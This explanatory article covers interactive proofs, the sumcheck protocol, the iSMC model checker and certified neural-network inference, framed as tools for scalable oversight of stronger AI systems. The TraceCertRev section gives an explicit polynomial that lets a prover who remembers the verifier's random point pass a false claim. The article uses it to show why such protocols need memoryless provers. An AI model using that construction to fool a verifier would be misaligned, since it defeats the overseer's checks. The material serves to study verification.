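# Interactive proofs that check a computation's trace, and their use in overseeing AI reasoning

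## How a computation can be checked without redoing it

In an interactive proof, one party, the prover, tries to convince another, the verifier, that a claim is true by answering questions about it. The prover may have any amount of computing power, and nobody needs to trust it. The verifier has far less computing power, chooses its questions partly at random, and ends by accepting or rejecting the claim. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff defined interactive proofs in 1985 with cryptography in mind. By 1990, complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems need, had shown that a weak verifier can check extremely long computations this way.

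AI safety researchers later took up the idea because the roles seem to fit. An AI model acts as the prover, and a person, or a small program that people understand well, acts as the verifier. How well they fit depends on the model's task. The strongest results cover computations made of exactly defined steps, and much of what people want from AI systems does not consist of such steps.

### Redoing the work, reading a certificate, asking questions

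*Making IP=PSPACE practical for Automated Reasoning* (Esparza, 2023) gives the example of a customer who sends a long logical formula to a rented server and wants to know whether any way of setting the variables to true or false makes the formula true. If the server finds such a setting, it sends it back, and the customer plugs it into the formula to check it. An ordinary laptop can do this for formulas that take up gigabytes. The setting is a certificate, an object that the prover (here, the server) sends once and the verifier (the customer) checks without further questions.

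Now suppose the server answers that no such setting exists. The customer has nothing to plug in. They could repeat the whole search, but then there was no point in renting the server. They could instead ask for a different kind of certificate, a written proof that every setting fails, but such proofs can be enormous. In Esparza's example, the customer pays 10 dollars for the answer and is offered a 10-terabyte proof for 10 dollars more. Esparza also cites a real case in which the proof took up almost 200 terabytes, which its makers reduced to a compressed certificate of 68 gigabytes. Dishonest servers are a realistic worry, since entrants in a contest for formula-solving programs have used the trick of answering "no such setting" whenever time was running out.

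The remaining option is for the verifier to question the server. The verifier asks for a small piece of information, looks at the answer, decides what to ask next, and continues until it accepts the result or finds a contradiction.

Conversation helps, however, only if the prover cannot predict the verifier's questions. If the verifier picks its questions by a fixed rule, the prover can work out the entire exchange in advance and send it as a certificate. The textbook chapter *Interactive proofs* uses this observation to prove that when the verifier uses no randomness, interactive proofs cover exactly the problems that already had short certificates.

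### An example with two graphs

A graph is a set of numbered dots with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if they are the same apart from the numbering. To prove that two graphs are isomorphic, the prover sends the renumbering that turns one into the other, and the verifier tries it out. To prove that they are not isomorphic is harder, since the prover has to rule out every renumbering, and two graphs with only 20 dots have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ of them. The textbook chapter presents non-isomorphism as a problem for which nobody knows a short certificate in general. It does have a very simple interactive proof:

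1. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two graphs, shuffles the numbers on its dots at random, and sends the result to the prover.
2. The prover replies with which of the two graphs it thinks the verifier started from.
3. The verifier compares the reply with its coin. If they disagree, it rejects the claim. If they agree, it starts another round.

If the graphs really are different, as claimed, the shuffled graph matches only one of them. A prover with enough computing power can always identify which one, so it passes every round.

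Suppose instead that the claim is false and the graphs are the same apart from the numbering. A random shuffle of one then looks exactly like a random shuffle of the other, so the message contains no information about the coin, and even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess. It passes one round with probability 1/2 and $k$ rounds with probability at most $2^{-k}$, which is less than one in a million after 20 rounds and less than one in a trillion after 40. The verifier only flips coins and shuffles numbers, so it doesn't need a method for solving the problem itself.

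The example shows both properties that an interactive proof must have. Completeness is the guarantee that the verifier accepts an honest prover with a true claim. Soundness is the guarantee that the verifier accepts a false claim only with a small, stated probability, whatever the prover does. (The formal definition in the textbook chapter is surprisingly lax: it asks for acceptance with probability at least 2/3 for true claims and at most 1/3 for false ones. Repeating the protocol and taking the majority verdict pushes both figures as close to certainty as anyone likes.)

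The probability in a soundness guarantee comes entirely from the verifier's random coin flips. It does not depend on how often provers lie or how clever they are, so the guarantee holds even for the worst prover anyone could build. That is its main attraction for someone supervising a system whose motives are unclear.

### Why random spot checks are weak

The graph protocol works because of a special feature of graphs. For computations in general, the obvious way to use randomness is for the prover to write down every step and the verifier to check a few at random.

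Take a computation of 1,000 steps in which exactly one step is wrong. A verifier that checks 30 steps at random finds the wrong one with probability 30/1,000 and misses it 97% of the time. To catch it with 99% probability, the verifier has to check 990 steps, which is hardly better than redoing the work. Spot checks do much better against widespread error: if 100 of the 1,000 steps were wrong, 30 checks would miss all of them only about 4% of the time. But a dishonest prover decides how many errors to make and where to put them, and often a single one will do. One flipped sign in the middle of a calculation can reverse the final answer while every other step follows correctly from the one before. (Some computations are robust, meaning that a few wrong answers along the way do not change the output. Spot checks become useful again there, as a later section explains.)

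So the verifier needs some way to make one local error visible almost everywhere.

### Spreading an error with polynomials

A polynomial is an expression such as $6x^2 + 7x + 1$, and its degree is the highest power of $x$ in it. Two different polynomials of degree at most $d$ agree on at most $d$ points. Their difference is also a polynomial of degree at most $d$, and it is zero wherever the two agree. A polynomial of degree at most $d$ has at most $d$ zeros unless it is zero everywhere. Computer scientists call this fact, along with its extension to several variables, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma.

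A small example shows how treating a record as a polynomial makes errors easier to find. The arithmetic uses the numbers 0 to 10 and keeps only the remainder after division by 11. These numbers form a finite field, a finite set in which addition, subtraction, multiplication and division (except by zero) work as usual. Suppose the correct record of a computation is 1, 3, 5, and a dishonest prover writes 1, 3, 6. If each record lists the values of a polynomial at $x = 0, 1, 2$, the correct record gives $2x + 1$ and the false one gives $6x^2 + 7x + 1$. Their difference, $6x(x-1)$, is zero only at 0 and 1. A verifier that compares the records at one randomly chosen position out of the original three finds the error with probability 1/3. If it compares the polynomials at a random point of the field, it finds the error with probability 9/11.

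For the computation with 1,000 steps, the record has 1,001 entries: the starting value and one result per step. These fit on a polynomial of degree at most 1,000. Suppose the field has $2^{61} - 1$ elements, about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$. *iSMC* (Czerner, Esparza and Winslow, 2026) uses this size in its experiments. If a false record differs from the true one in a single entry, the two polynomials agree at the other 1,000 entries. The lemma allows no more than 1,000 points of agreement, so they disagree at every other point in the field. One evaluation at a random point therefore misses the error with probability of about $4 \times 10^{-16}$, compared with 97% for thirty spot checks.

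A verifier that already had the true polynomial would not need a prover. But the verifier does have the problem itself, which it can also rewrite as a polynomial, a step called arithmetization. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes $xy$, "not x" becomes $1 - x$, and "x or y" becomes $x + y - xy$. These polynomials match the logic exactly on zeros and ones, but they also have values at other points, such as $x = 4$ or $x = 9$, where the verifier queries the prover.

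As an example of the sumcheck protocol, suppose the prover claims that "x or y" is true for all 4 settings of its two variables. The correct count is 3, because the formula is false when both variables are false.

1. The verifier asks for a polynomial in $x$ alone, the sum of $x + y - xy$ over $y = 0$ and $y = 1$. The true answer is $x + 1$.
2. The verifier adds up the values of this polynomial at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ and compares the result with the claim. The true polynomial gives $1 + 2 = 3$, so a prover that has claimed 4 cannot send it. It has to send something else, say $2x + 1$, which gives $1 + 3 = 4$ and passes.
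3. The verifier picks a random point, say $x = 4$. The prover's polynomial gives 9 there. The verifier works out the sum from the formula and gets $4 + 1 = 5$. It rejects.

The prover's line and the true line cross in at most one point, so the lie survives only if the verifier happens to pick that point. With more variables the verifier does not work out the sum in step 3. It treats "the total at $x = 4$ is 9" as a new claim with one variable fewer, and runs the same steps on that. A false claim has to get lucky in at least one of the rounds, which happens with probability of at most about $nd/p$ for $n$ variables, degree $d$ and a field of $p$ elements. ($p$ also has to exceed the largest possible count, or a wrong total could pass for the right one.)

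A formula with 100 variables has about $10^{30}$ settings, but the verifier needs only 100 short rounds and one evaluation of the formula's polynomial at a random point. Unlike with the graphs, the verifier does not have to keep its random choices secret, as long as it makes each one after the prover has committed to a polynomial.

### How far the method reaches

In 1990 Shamir built on the sumcheck protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan had just found, to prove that two classes of problems, IP and PSPACE, are the same. IP is the class of yes-or-no problems that have an interactive proof with a fast verifier. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. ("Fast" and "modest" mean that the time or memory needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, which is called polynomial growth.)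 So a prover that knows the answer to a PSPACE problem can convince a fast verifier of it, even if computing the answer would take longer than the age of the universe. This was a surprise because, according to the textbook chapter, the general feeling had been that interaction added only slightly to what certificates could do.

NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have short certificates that a computer can check quickly. If NP and PSPACE were the same class, the prover could send such a certificate for any problem in PSPACE instead of answering questions. Complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ, but no one has proved it. The more famous question of whether P = NP, or whether every problem with short certificates also has a fast solution, is also open. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow wrote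 that the answer is likely "no" and that he did not expect to live to see a proof, by human or machine.

It is also unclear how long the certificates would have to be. "Longer than any polynomial" is now a safer expectation than "exponentially long", the phrase researchers often use. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reported that in October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow every solver for logical formulas must be.

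### Oversight and oracles

Scalable oversight is the study of how a weaker overseer can judge the work of a stronger AI system. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two standard definitions. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described it as making limited human oversight go far enough to train a model well. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues described it as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors. *Comprehension Audits* also notes that there is no documented case of a frontier AI lab using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

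*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of training a language model to write legal contracts. To grade a single draft, a lawyer has to judge whether every passage is right, and this produces just one training label. The lawyer would have much less to read if the model could prove that the draft is sound while the lawyer judged only a handful of passages.

Nobody can write the lawyer's judgement down as a formula, so theorists represent it with an oracle, a black box that anyone can query but nobody can look into. An oracle can also stand for an outside database such as the web. The model treats every answer from the oracle as correct, and the verifier checks that the prover used those answers faithfully.

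Oracles break the polynomial method at its last step, where the verifier evaluates the problem's polynomial at a random point. A lawyer acting as the oracle, for example, can decide whether a clause is valid, but can't answer when a variable that should be 0 or 1 has the value 4. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, points out that the proof of IP = PSPACE does not carry over to computations with an oracle, and reports that Bouland and colleagues constructed an oracle for which some problem that a quantum computer solves quickly has no interactive proof. The approaches in later sections are largely ways around this obstacle. Some keep human judgement out of the computation, some have two models debate each other, and some accept only computations that tolerate a few wrong answers.

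### Four costs

Comparing these approaches means keeping apart four costs that are easy to run together:

- The solver's work is the computing that it took to get the answer in the first place. Answering the verifier's questions comes on top of this, and a protocol that multiplied the bill by a thousand would find few users.
- The trace's length is the number of entries in the execution trace, the recorded sequence of operations that the solver carried out, with the decisions it took at each branch. It can be far smaller than the solver's work, because a single entry such as "intersect these two sets" may stand for hours of computing. Czerner and colleagues built the program iSMC around this difference.
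- The verifier's work is everything the verifier does itself, which includes reading the trace, choosing questions and checking the answers.
- The number of human judgements is the number of times the verifier has to consult an oracle that stands for a person. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, count oracle queries separately from running time, and for good reason. A verifier might need only a second of computer time and still call for 1,000 expert opinions. At five minutes each, these would take more than 80 hours, and a faster computer would not shorten them.

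## How the iSMC model checker certifies its answers

A model checker is a program that decides whether a system with exactly defined states, such as a chip design, meets its specification. In May 2026 Czerner and colleagues published iSMC, the first model checker that lets a verifier question it about its answers. It is the best evidence so far that checking a computation through its trace can work in practice. The prover takes only about twice as long as solving alone, and the verifier never repeats the solver's work. In the basic version of the protocol, the bound on errors holds for every prover.

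### Sets of states as small graphs

A chip with 100 one-bit memory cells has $2^{100}$ states, or about $10^{30}$. A typical question is whether the chip can get from every initial state to a state with some property $p$, such as "the machine is idle". A model checker can answer this by working backwards. It starts with the set of states where $p$ holds, adds every state that can reach the set in one step, and repeats this until a pass adds nothing. If the final set contains all the initial states, the answer is yes.

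No computer can list $10^{30}$ states one by one. Symbolic model checkers instead store a set of states as a function of the 100 cells that is true for states in the set and false for all others. The union of two sets becomes "or", their intersection becomes "and", and the empty set becomes the function that is false everywhere. The rules for how the chip moves between states also form such a function, with 100 variables for the old state and 100 for the new one.

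iSMC stores these functions as binary decision diagrams (BDDs). Each node of a BDD carries a variable and has two outgoing arrows, one for 0 and one for 1. To find the function's value for some state, you start at the top node, follow the arrows that match the state, and read off the 0 or 1 at the bottom. The variables come in the same order on every path. The software merges nodes that represent the same function and drops nodes whose two arrows lead to the same place.

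A BDD can be much smaller than the function's truth table. For example, the function that is true when an odd number of its 100 variables are 1 has a truth table with about $10^{30}$ rows. Its BDD has only 199 nodes with variables, because all that matters at each level is whether the number of ones so far is odd or even.

Once the order of the variables is fixed, every function has exactly one BDD. The software can therefore check whether two sets are equal in a single step, by comparing their top nodes. Combining two sets, for example by computing "f and g", can take as many steps as the product of the two BDDs' sizes, so two BDDs with a million nodes each may need $10^{12}$ steps.

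### The trace and the circuit

iSMC has three modules. The solver finds the answer, the prover defends it, and the verifier questions the prover. The solver and the prover run on the rented server, and the verifier runs on the customer's own machine.

The solver's execution trace lists its BDD operations, with an assertion at each branch about which way the program went. Suppose the solver works on the question about property $p$ and its loop ends after the second pass. Write $I$ for the set of initial states and $\text{Pre}(C)$ for the states from which one step leads into $C$. The trace then looks roughly like this:

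1. $C_0 = p$
2. $C_1 = C_0 \text{ or } \text{Pre}(C_0)$
3. Assertion: $C_1$ differs from $C_0$, so the loop continues.
4. $C_2 = C_1 \text{ or } \text{Pre}(C_1)$
5. Assertion: $C_2$ equals $C_1$, so the loop ends.
6. $D = I \text{ and not } C_2$
7. Assertion: $D$ is empty, so the answer is yes.

If all three assertions are true, $C_2$ contains every state that can reach $p$ and every initial state, and the answer is correct.

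The verifier reads every line of the trace, so its work grows with the trace's length, but it never computes $C_1$ or any other set itself. By reading, it can check that the trace lists the right operations in the right order for the customer's question. It can't tell from reading alone whether the assertions are true, so the rest of the protocol, which Czerner and colleagues call TraceCert, checks them.

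The verifier first turns the trace into a circuit, in which each operation becomes one or more gates. The circuit needs only constants, variables, the usual logical operations, gates that set a variable to 0 or 1, and gates that rename a variable. These gates can also express $\text{Pre}(C)$, which means "there is a next state that the chip can move to and that lies in $C$", because "there is a value of $x$ for which $f$ is true" is the same as "$f$ with $x = 0$, or $f$ with $x = 1$". The circuit grows in proportion to the size of the trace and of the formulas that describe the chip. Each assertion becomes an equivalence claim, which states that two gates compute the same function or that they do not.

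The circuit is quick to build because the verifier treats each gate as one symbol, even when the gate represents a function whose BDD has millions of nodes.

### Keeping the degrees low

The verifier now turns each gate into a polynomial, using the translation from the previous section. Every "and" multiplies two polynomials, so the degree can double with each layer of the circuit. This was not a problem in the small examples, but after 61 layers the degree can exceed the number of elements in the field that iSMC uses. Two different polynomials could then agree at every point, so evaluating them at a random point would not show that they are the same.

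The protocol keeps degrees low by replacing every power of a variable with the variable itself, so that $x_1x_2^3 - 2x_1x_2^2 + 4$ becomes $-x_1x_2 + 4$. This doesn't change the polynomial's value when each variable is 0 (false) or 1 (true), because every positive power of 0 is 0 and every power of 1 is 1. For a polynomial $p$ in one variable, the reduced version is $(1-x)\,p(0) + x\,p(1)$, the straight line through its values at 0 and 1. The protocol places one reduction gate per variable after every logical operation, so every polynomial the prover has to send has degree at most 2.

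Reduction also ensures that two gates have the same polynomial exactly when they compute the same function. Without it, "x" and "x and x" would have different polynomials, $x$ and $x^2$, even though they are the same function, and an honest prover that claimed they were equal would fail the test.

To check a claim that two gates compute the same function, the verifier picks a random value for each of the $n$ variables and asks the prover for both gates' values at that point. If the answers differ, the verifier rejects. If they agree but the gates compute different functions, at least one of the answers is false, except with probability at most $n/|F|$, where $|F|$ is the number of elements in the field. For a claim that two gates compute different functions, the prover names a point where they differ. In both cases, the verifier is left with claims that a given gate has a given value at a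 given point.

The trace can also contain a claim about how many settings make a function true. The trick for this one comes from an earlier protocol, CPCertify, by Couillard, Czerner and colleagues (2023), in *Making IP = PSPACE Practical*. On a straight line, the value at 1/2 is the average of the values at 0 and 1. Setting every variable of a reduced polynomial to 1/2 therefore gives the average over all settings, which is the number of true ones divided by $2^n$. For "x or y" the value is $1/2 + 1/2 - 1/4 = 3/4$, so 3 of the 4 settings are true. (In a finite field, 1/2 is the element that gives 1 when doubled.)

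### One round per gate

The verifier starts at the circuit's outputs and works towards its inputs, with one round of questions for each gate. In each round it replaces a claim about the gate by claims about the gates that feed into it. What it does depends on the kind of gate:

- For "f and g" with claimed value $k$, it asks for the values of $f$ and $g$ at the same point and checks that their product is $k$. If $k$ is false, at least one of these two values has to be false as well. Other logical operations work in the same way.
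- For a gate that reduces the degree of $x$, it asks for the polynomial before the reduction, with every variable except $x$ held fixed. It checks that the reduced version of this polynomial gives the claimed value. Then it picks a new random value $r$ for $x$ and passes on the claim that the unreduced polynomial has the value $p(r)$ there.
- For a gate that sets or renames a variable, it adjusts the point and passes the claim on without asking anything.

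Several gates may use the output of the same gate, so the verifier can have several claims about that gate, each at a different point. The verifier merges these claims before it starts the round. For each variable in turn, it asks for each claim's polynomial in that variable, then moves all the claims to the same random value of the variable. After the last variable, all the claims are about the same point, and the verifier rejects if their values there differ.

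The last claims are about the constants and the variables themselves, and the verifier can check them without help. The variable $x$ at the point $x = 7$ has the value 7. Because the formulas for the chip are part of the circuit, these final checks tie the whole chain of claims to the problem that the customer actually sent. (It is also the place where a computation that consults an oracle would get stuck.)

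During the protocol, a false claim can be replaced by a true one only by chance. This happens with probability at most $2n/|F|$ when the claims about one gate are merged, and at most $2/|F|$ at each reduction gate. A trace with $N$ operations leads to at most $N$ mergers and $nN$ reduction gates. The equivalence claims add $n/|F|$, so the total error probability is at most $(4nN + n)/|F|$. With 100 variables, a million operations and the field of $2^{61} - 1$ elements, this is about $2 \times 10^{-10}$. In the experiments of Czerner and colleagues, the error probability never exceeded $2.54 \times 10^{-7}$. A customer who wants more certainty can use a larger field or run the protocol twice.

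The verifier's running time is $O(n^2\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the length of the trace. This bound has no term for the size of the BDDs.

### A lie about "x and x"

The smallest interesting case is the circuit "x and x" followed by a reduction gate. The product is $x^2$, which the gate reduces to $x$. Its value at 1/2 is 1/2, so one of the two settings of $x$ makes the formula true. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that both settings do, so it claims that the value at 1/2 is 1.

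1. The verifier asks for the polynomial before the reduction. It checks that the average of $p(0)$ and $p(1)$ is 1. The true polynomial, $x^2$, gives only 1/2, so the prover can't send it without exposing its own lie. It sends $p(x) = 2x^2$ instead, which gives $(0 + 2)/2 = 1$ and passes.
2. The verifier picks a random point, say $r = 3$. The prover has now committed itself to the claim that "x and x" has the value $p(3) = 18$ there.
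3. The verifier asks for the value of $x$ at this point, and the square of the answer has to be 18. But the verifier knows that the variable $x$ has the value 3 at the point 3, and $3^2$ is 9. It rejects.

The lie goes undetected only if $2r^2 = r^2$, which requires the verifier to pick $r = 0$. The chance of that is 1 in $2.3 \times 10^{18}$. Some other false polynomials agree with $x^2$ at two points, which gives the bound of $2/|F|$ for a reduction gate.

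### Why honest answers are cheap

For decades, interactive proofs were impractical because the prover was too slow. The provers in the original proofs of IP = PSPACE essentially go through every setting of the variables. Czerner, Esparza and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* that such a prover could handle at most 33 variables in 20 minutes at ten million settings per second. Proving an answer that a solver finds in a second would then take years.

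Couillard and colleagues found that a BDD solver already computes nearly everything the prover needs. Each BDD represents a reduced polynomial. If a node carries the variable $x$, and its arrows for 0 and 1 lead to nodes with polynomials $u$ and $v$, then its polynomial is $(1-x)u + xv$. The prover can evaluate the polynomial at any point by walking through the BDD once.

An ordinary BDD cannot represent the polynomials before reduction, because they contain squares. The usual algorithm for "f and g" works down the two BDDs from the top, one variable at a time. Stopping it partway leaves a graph whose upper part is finished and whose lower part consists of pairs of nodes not yet combined. This graph represents exactly the polynomial that has been reduced in the upper variables but not the lower ones. The prover therefore only has to keep the solver's intermediate states, which the solver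 would otherwise overwrite.

iSMC does this by storing up to three linked versions of each node. In the tests, solving and answering all the questions together took on average 2.00 times as long as solving alone, and never more than 2.8 times as long.

### A prover that has to forget

Certification takes more memory as well as more time. The solver works through the circuit from the inputs to the outputs, but the verifier sends its queries in the opposite order. The prover therefore has to keep the BDDs of all the gates until the end, whereas a normal solver discards most of them along the way.

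Czerner and colleagues also built a version called TraceCertRev, which checks gates in the order the solver computes them. At the start, the verifier chooses one random value for each variable and keeps it for the whole run. Soon after the solver computes a gate, the verifier checks it and stores a single number for that gate. The solver can then delete the BDDs it no longer needs.

The trouble is that the prover now learns the random point before it has to commit to a polynomial. In the example, the verifier would first ask for the value of $x$ at $r$, and only afterwards for the polynomial of "x and x". A prover that remembers $r$ can always cheat, by sending

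$$p(x) = \frac{(r-2)x^2 + rx}{r-1}.$$

For $r = 3$ this is $(x^2 + 3x)/2$. The average of $p(0) = 0$ and $p(1) = 2$ is 1, as the false claim requires, and $p(3) = 9 = 3^2$, as the truth requires. Both checks pass. (For $r = 1$ the formula divides by zero, but the constant polynomial 1 does the job. The published version has $r$ in the denominator, which is a slip: for $r = 3$ it gives an average of 2/3 and fails the protocol's own check.)

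So the reverse version is sound only if the prover forgets each question before it hears the next. In a talk about the 2023 protocol, Czerner, Couillard and colleagues (2023), in *Making IP = PSPACE Practical*, described this as a prover with a reset button. They pointed out that it is equivalent to questioning several provers that cannot talk to each other. (A later section returns to this idea for AI models, which a verifier can rewind.)

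Czerner and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for a solver that may have bugs but wasn't designed to deceive. They add that if the prover's code is public, a verifier can analyse it to check that the prover stores nothing between questions. That helps only if the customer also knows that the server runs the published code, and a customer who rents an untrusted server usually doesn't. The basic protocol doesn't need this assumption, but it uses more memory.

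### What the tests found

Czerner and colleagues took their benchmarks from the 2025 edition of a hardware model checking competition. They kept only the 53 problems that iSMC could finish within 15 minutes, so the results cover only cases where the method works. On these problems, the verifier took at most 3.6 seconds and was on average 33.4 times faster than the prover. The verifier's speed advantage grew with the size of the problem.

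This slows the solver, which took on average 5.84 times as long as NuSMV, a mature BDD-based model checker that offers no certification. On average, the prover takes twice as long as the solver, and the verifier takes a thirty-third of the prover's time. Multiplying these averages gives only a rough figure, but it suggests that the verifier takes about a third as long as NuSMV would need to solve the problem from scratch. A customer who trusts NuSMV and has a decent computer therefore gains little on a typical benchmark from this set. The gain is larger for big problems, and for customers who do not want to trust a large and complicated solver.

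Most of iSMC's slowdown comes from lacking a relational product. Without one, a solver computes $\text{Pre}(C)$ by combining the chip's rules with the set $C$ and then removing the variables for the next state. The intermediate result can be much bigger than either the input or the output. NuSMV's relational product does both steps in one pass and never builds the full intermediate result. How to certify a relational product directly is an open problem. It is plausibly hard because TraceCert queries exactly the intermediate gates that a relational product skips.

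Two other weaknesses concern the trace. It can be exponentially long in the worst case, and on some benchmarks with long traces and small BDDs, the verifier took almost as long as the prover. A 40-bit counter illustrates both. To check whether the counter can reach its highest value, a solver working backwards adds one state per pass, so it needs about a trillion passes. Each set it builds is a range of numbers with a BDD of a few dozen nodes. The verifier would have to read trillions of lines, and carrying out each line takes only slightly longer than reading it.

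A different algorithm avoids the long trace by working out which states are two steps apart, then four, then eight, and so on. About 40 doublings cover the whole counter, and the algorithm's traces always have polynomial length. But Czerner and colleagues note that it is much less efficient for the solver, so the server would have to do more work to reduce the customer's.

iSMC handles more kinds of properties than most earlier certifying model checkers. Several of those handle only safety properties, which state that something bad never happens, while iSMC accepts any property in computation tree logic, a standard language for statements about what a system can or must eventually do. Even for questions about a bounded number of steps, the earlier tools' certificates can grow exponentially, while the iSMC verifier's running time stays polynomial.

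### From quantified formulas to SAT solvers

The work behind iSMC began with quantified Boolean formulas (QBF), which are logical formulas with "for every" and "there is", such as "for every x there is a y that differs from x". Couillard and colleagues built a BDD library named blic, which acts as the prover in CPCertify, and a QBF solver on top of it. With a limit of ten minutes per problem, the solver finished 96 of 172 competition problems, while three leading solvers finished 98, 91 and 87. Couillard and colleagues had chosen a category that suits BDDs, so the result shows that a BDD solver can certify its answers and stay competitive on such problems, but it is weak evidence about QBF in general.

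Checking times differed much more. On the hardest problems from a family about a domino game, blic took about 25 seconds to solve each one and certify the answer, and its verifier took one second. The competing BDD-based solver needed about 80 minutes and produced a proof of more than 7 gigabytes, which its checker took about an hour and a half to read. Part of this gap comes from the competitor's use of Python and a text format. As with iSMC, blic's verifier did worst on formulas with many variables and very small BDDs.

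blic could in principle certify any computation made of BDD operations, including model checking. But it handled equivalence and renaming gates slowly, and it lacked the shared cache that BDD programs normally use to avoid computing the same thing twice. When Czerner and colleagues ran iSMC on the older software and then on their own, with the reverse protocol, the new version was 2.26 times faster on average, and up to 73 times faster in the best case. It used about one sixteenth of the memory. That saving depends on a prover that forgets.

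The obvious next target is SAT, the problem of the customer with the long formula. The hard case is to prove unsatisfiability, meaning that the formula has no solution, and the best solvers for this do not use BDDs. They rely on conflict-driven clause learning, a search that derives a new clause from every dead end so as not to run into it again. (A clause is an "or" of variables and negated variables, and a SAT formula is usually a long list of clauses that all have to be true.)

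The 2026 paper on UNSAT deals with the Davis–Putnam procedure, which is related to these solvers but older, dating from the 1960s. The procedure removes one variable at a time. To remove $x$, it combines each pair of clauses of the form "$x$ or A" and "not $x$ or B" into "A or B", a step known as resolution, and then discards every clause that contains $x$. If an empty clause remains at the end, the formula has no solution.

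To certify this procedure, the authors needed an operation on polynomials that mirrors the removal of a variable, and the usual translation does not allow one. In the version they start from, 0 stands for true, "and" becomes a sum, "or" becomes a product, "x" becomes $1 - x$ and "not x" becomes $x$. Let $a$ be the sum of the polynomials that accompany $x$ in its clauses, $b$ the same for "not x", and $c$ the sum for all the other clauses. The formula's polynomial is then

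$$(1-x)a + xb + c = (b-a)x + (a+c),$$

and after the removal of $x$ it should be $ab + c$. But the prover's polynomial contains only $b - a$ and $a + c$. With $a = 0, b = 1, c = 1$ and with $a = 1, b = 2, c = 0$ it is $x + 1$ both times, while $ab + c$ is 1 in one case and 2 in the other.

The solution is to translate "not x" as $x^3$. This gives the same results for true and false, but the polynomial becomes $bx^3 - ax + (a + c)$. Because $a$ and $b$ now appear in separate coefficients, the verifier can work out $ab + c$. This example shows that a step with an exact meaning may still need a new idea before anyone can certify it.

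The resulting program, icdp, solved 79 of 108 test formulas within 20 minutes. Its verifier makes up about 100 of the tool's 2,500 lines of code and never took more than 0.2 milliseconds. The standard checker for modern proofs took up to 347 milliseconds on the same formulas, although the authors expect a newer proof format to narrow or close the gap. The messages also stayed short. Extending the fitted curve to a one-petabyte proof gives roughly 200 kilobytes of communication, though no test came near that size.

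None of this helps users of modern solvers yet. The state-of-the-art solver kissat was about 100,000 times faster than icdp, mostly because Davis–Putnam is so slow. Switching to icdp would make verification a fraction of a second faster but solving far slower.

*A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, November 2026) removed the restriction to Davis–Putnam. Its protocol, ResCertify, works for any proof of unsatisfiability that consists of resolution steps, in whatever order the solver found them. Unlike iSMC's verifier, ResCertify's verifier reads only the length of the computation's record, not the record itself. The prover encodes the proof in three polynomials. One lists the clauses, and the other two give, for each derived clause, the positions of the two earlier clauses from which it follows. Because every line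 must obey the same rule, the verifier can test the rule for all lines at once at random points. The verifier's running time grows in proportion to the formula's size, but only with the logarithm of the proof's length.

Like the reverse version of TraceCert, ResCertify needs either two provers that do not communicate or one prover that answers some of the questions without any memory of the others. The ResCertify paper is stricter about this than the iSMC paper. It notes that a verifier can check neither condition, and concludes that such protocols protect against errors but are unsuitable where somebody might attack the system.

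ResCertify's provers took about 150 times as long as the SAT solver picosat on formulas with at most 250 variables. A proposed extension handles a more compact kind of proof, in which one line can combine many resolution steps. But DRAT, the proof format that most modern solvers write, also permits lines that do not follow from earlier ones and only keep a solvable formula solvable, and the extension does not cover those. Nobody has yet found a protocol with a single, fully untrusted prover whose overhead is small for clause-learning solvers.

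### Three conditions for the saving

iSMC's verifier can do much less work than the solver because three things are true of BDD computations:

1. Every step comes from a fixed list of operations with exact meanings. iSMC's BDD library has ten of them, and each is a precise statement about functions. The verifier never has to judge whether a step was reasonable, only whether the claimed result is the true one.
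2. Each step has a polynomial form of low degree. "And" is a product, and the reduction gates keep the degree at 2. An exact meaning alone does not guarantee this, as the relational product and the failed first translation of resolution show.
3. Carrying out a step costs far more than recording it. One line of a trace can stand for a trillion operations on BDD nodes, and the verifier saves the difference. With the 40-bit counter there is almost no difference to save. The same goes for a trace that lists single multiplications, since writing one down takes about as long as doing it. ResCertify can do without this condition because its verifier never reads the proof, but it has to trust that its provers do not communicate or remember.

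## Proving that a neural network ran as claimed

A neural network computes its answers through a fixed list of exactly defined steps, even though the answers can be hard to explain. A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer mostly multiplies numbers by the model's weights, which are set during training, and adds up the products. It also applies a few other functions, such as an exponential and a square root. After the last layer, every token in the vocabulary has a score, and a simple rule uses the scores to pick the next token. Engineers call one trip through all the layers a forward pass.

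A provider can therefore prove that it ran a particular model on a particular input. Customers may want this proof because they see only the model's text and can't tell whether the provider switched to a cheaper model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) also mentions uses in internal security and in checking whether developers comply with rules on the pace of AI development. Such proofs now exist for models with tens or hundreds of billions of weights, but they are less useful for overseeing an AI system's reasoning than one might hope.

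### Sumcheck, layer by layer

iSMC's verifier spends a round of questions on each gate. With a neural network this would be hopeless, because sending 4,096 tokens through a model with 32 billion weights takes more than $10^{14}$ multiplications. But nearly all of these multiplications belong to long sums of products, and the sumcheck protocol, which earlier counted the solutions of a formula, can check a whole sum at once. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum published a way to chain sumchecks from a computation's output back to its input in 2008. It is known by their initials, GKR.

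Suppose a toy network has two layers, with two outputs per layer, and its input is $x = (1, 2)$. The first layer has the weights $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 2)$, so its outputs are $1 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 2 = 3$ and $0 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 2 = 4$, written $h = (3, 4)$. The second layer has the weights $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$, which gives the final output $(10, 15)$. A dishonest prover claims that the final output is $(10, 16)$.

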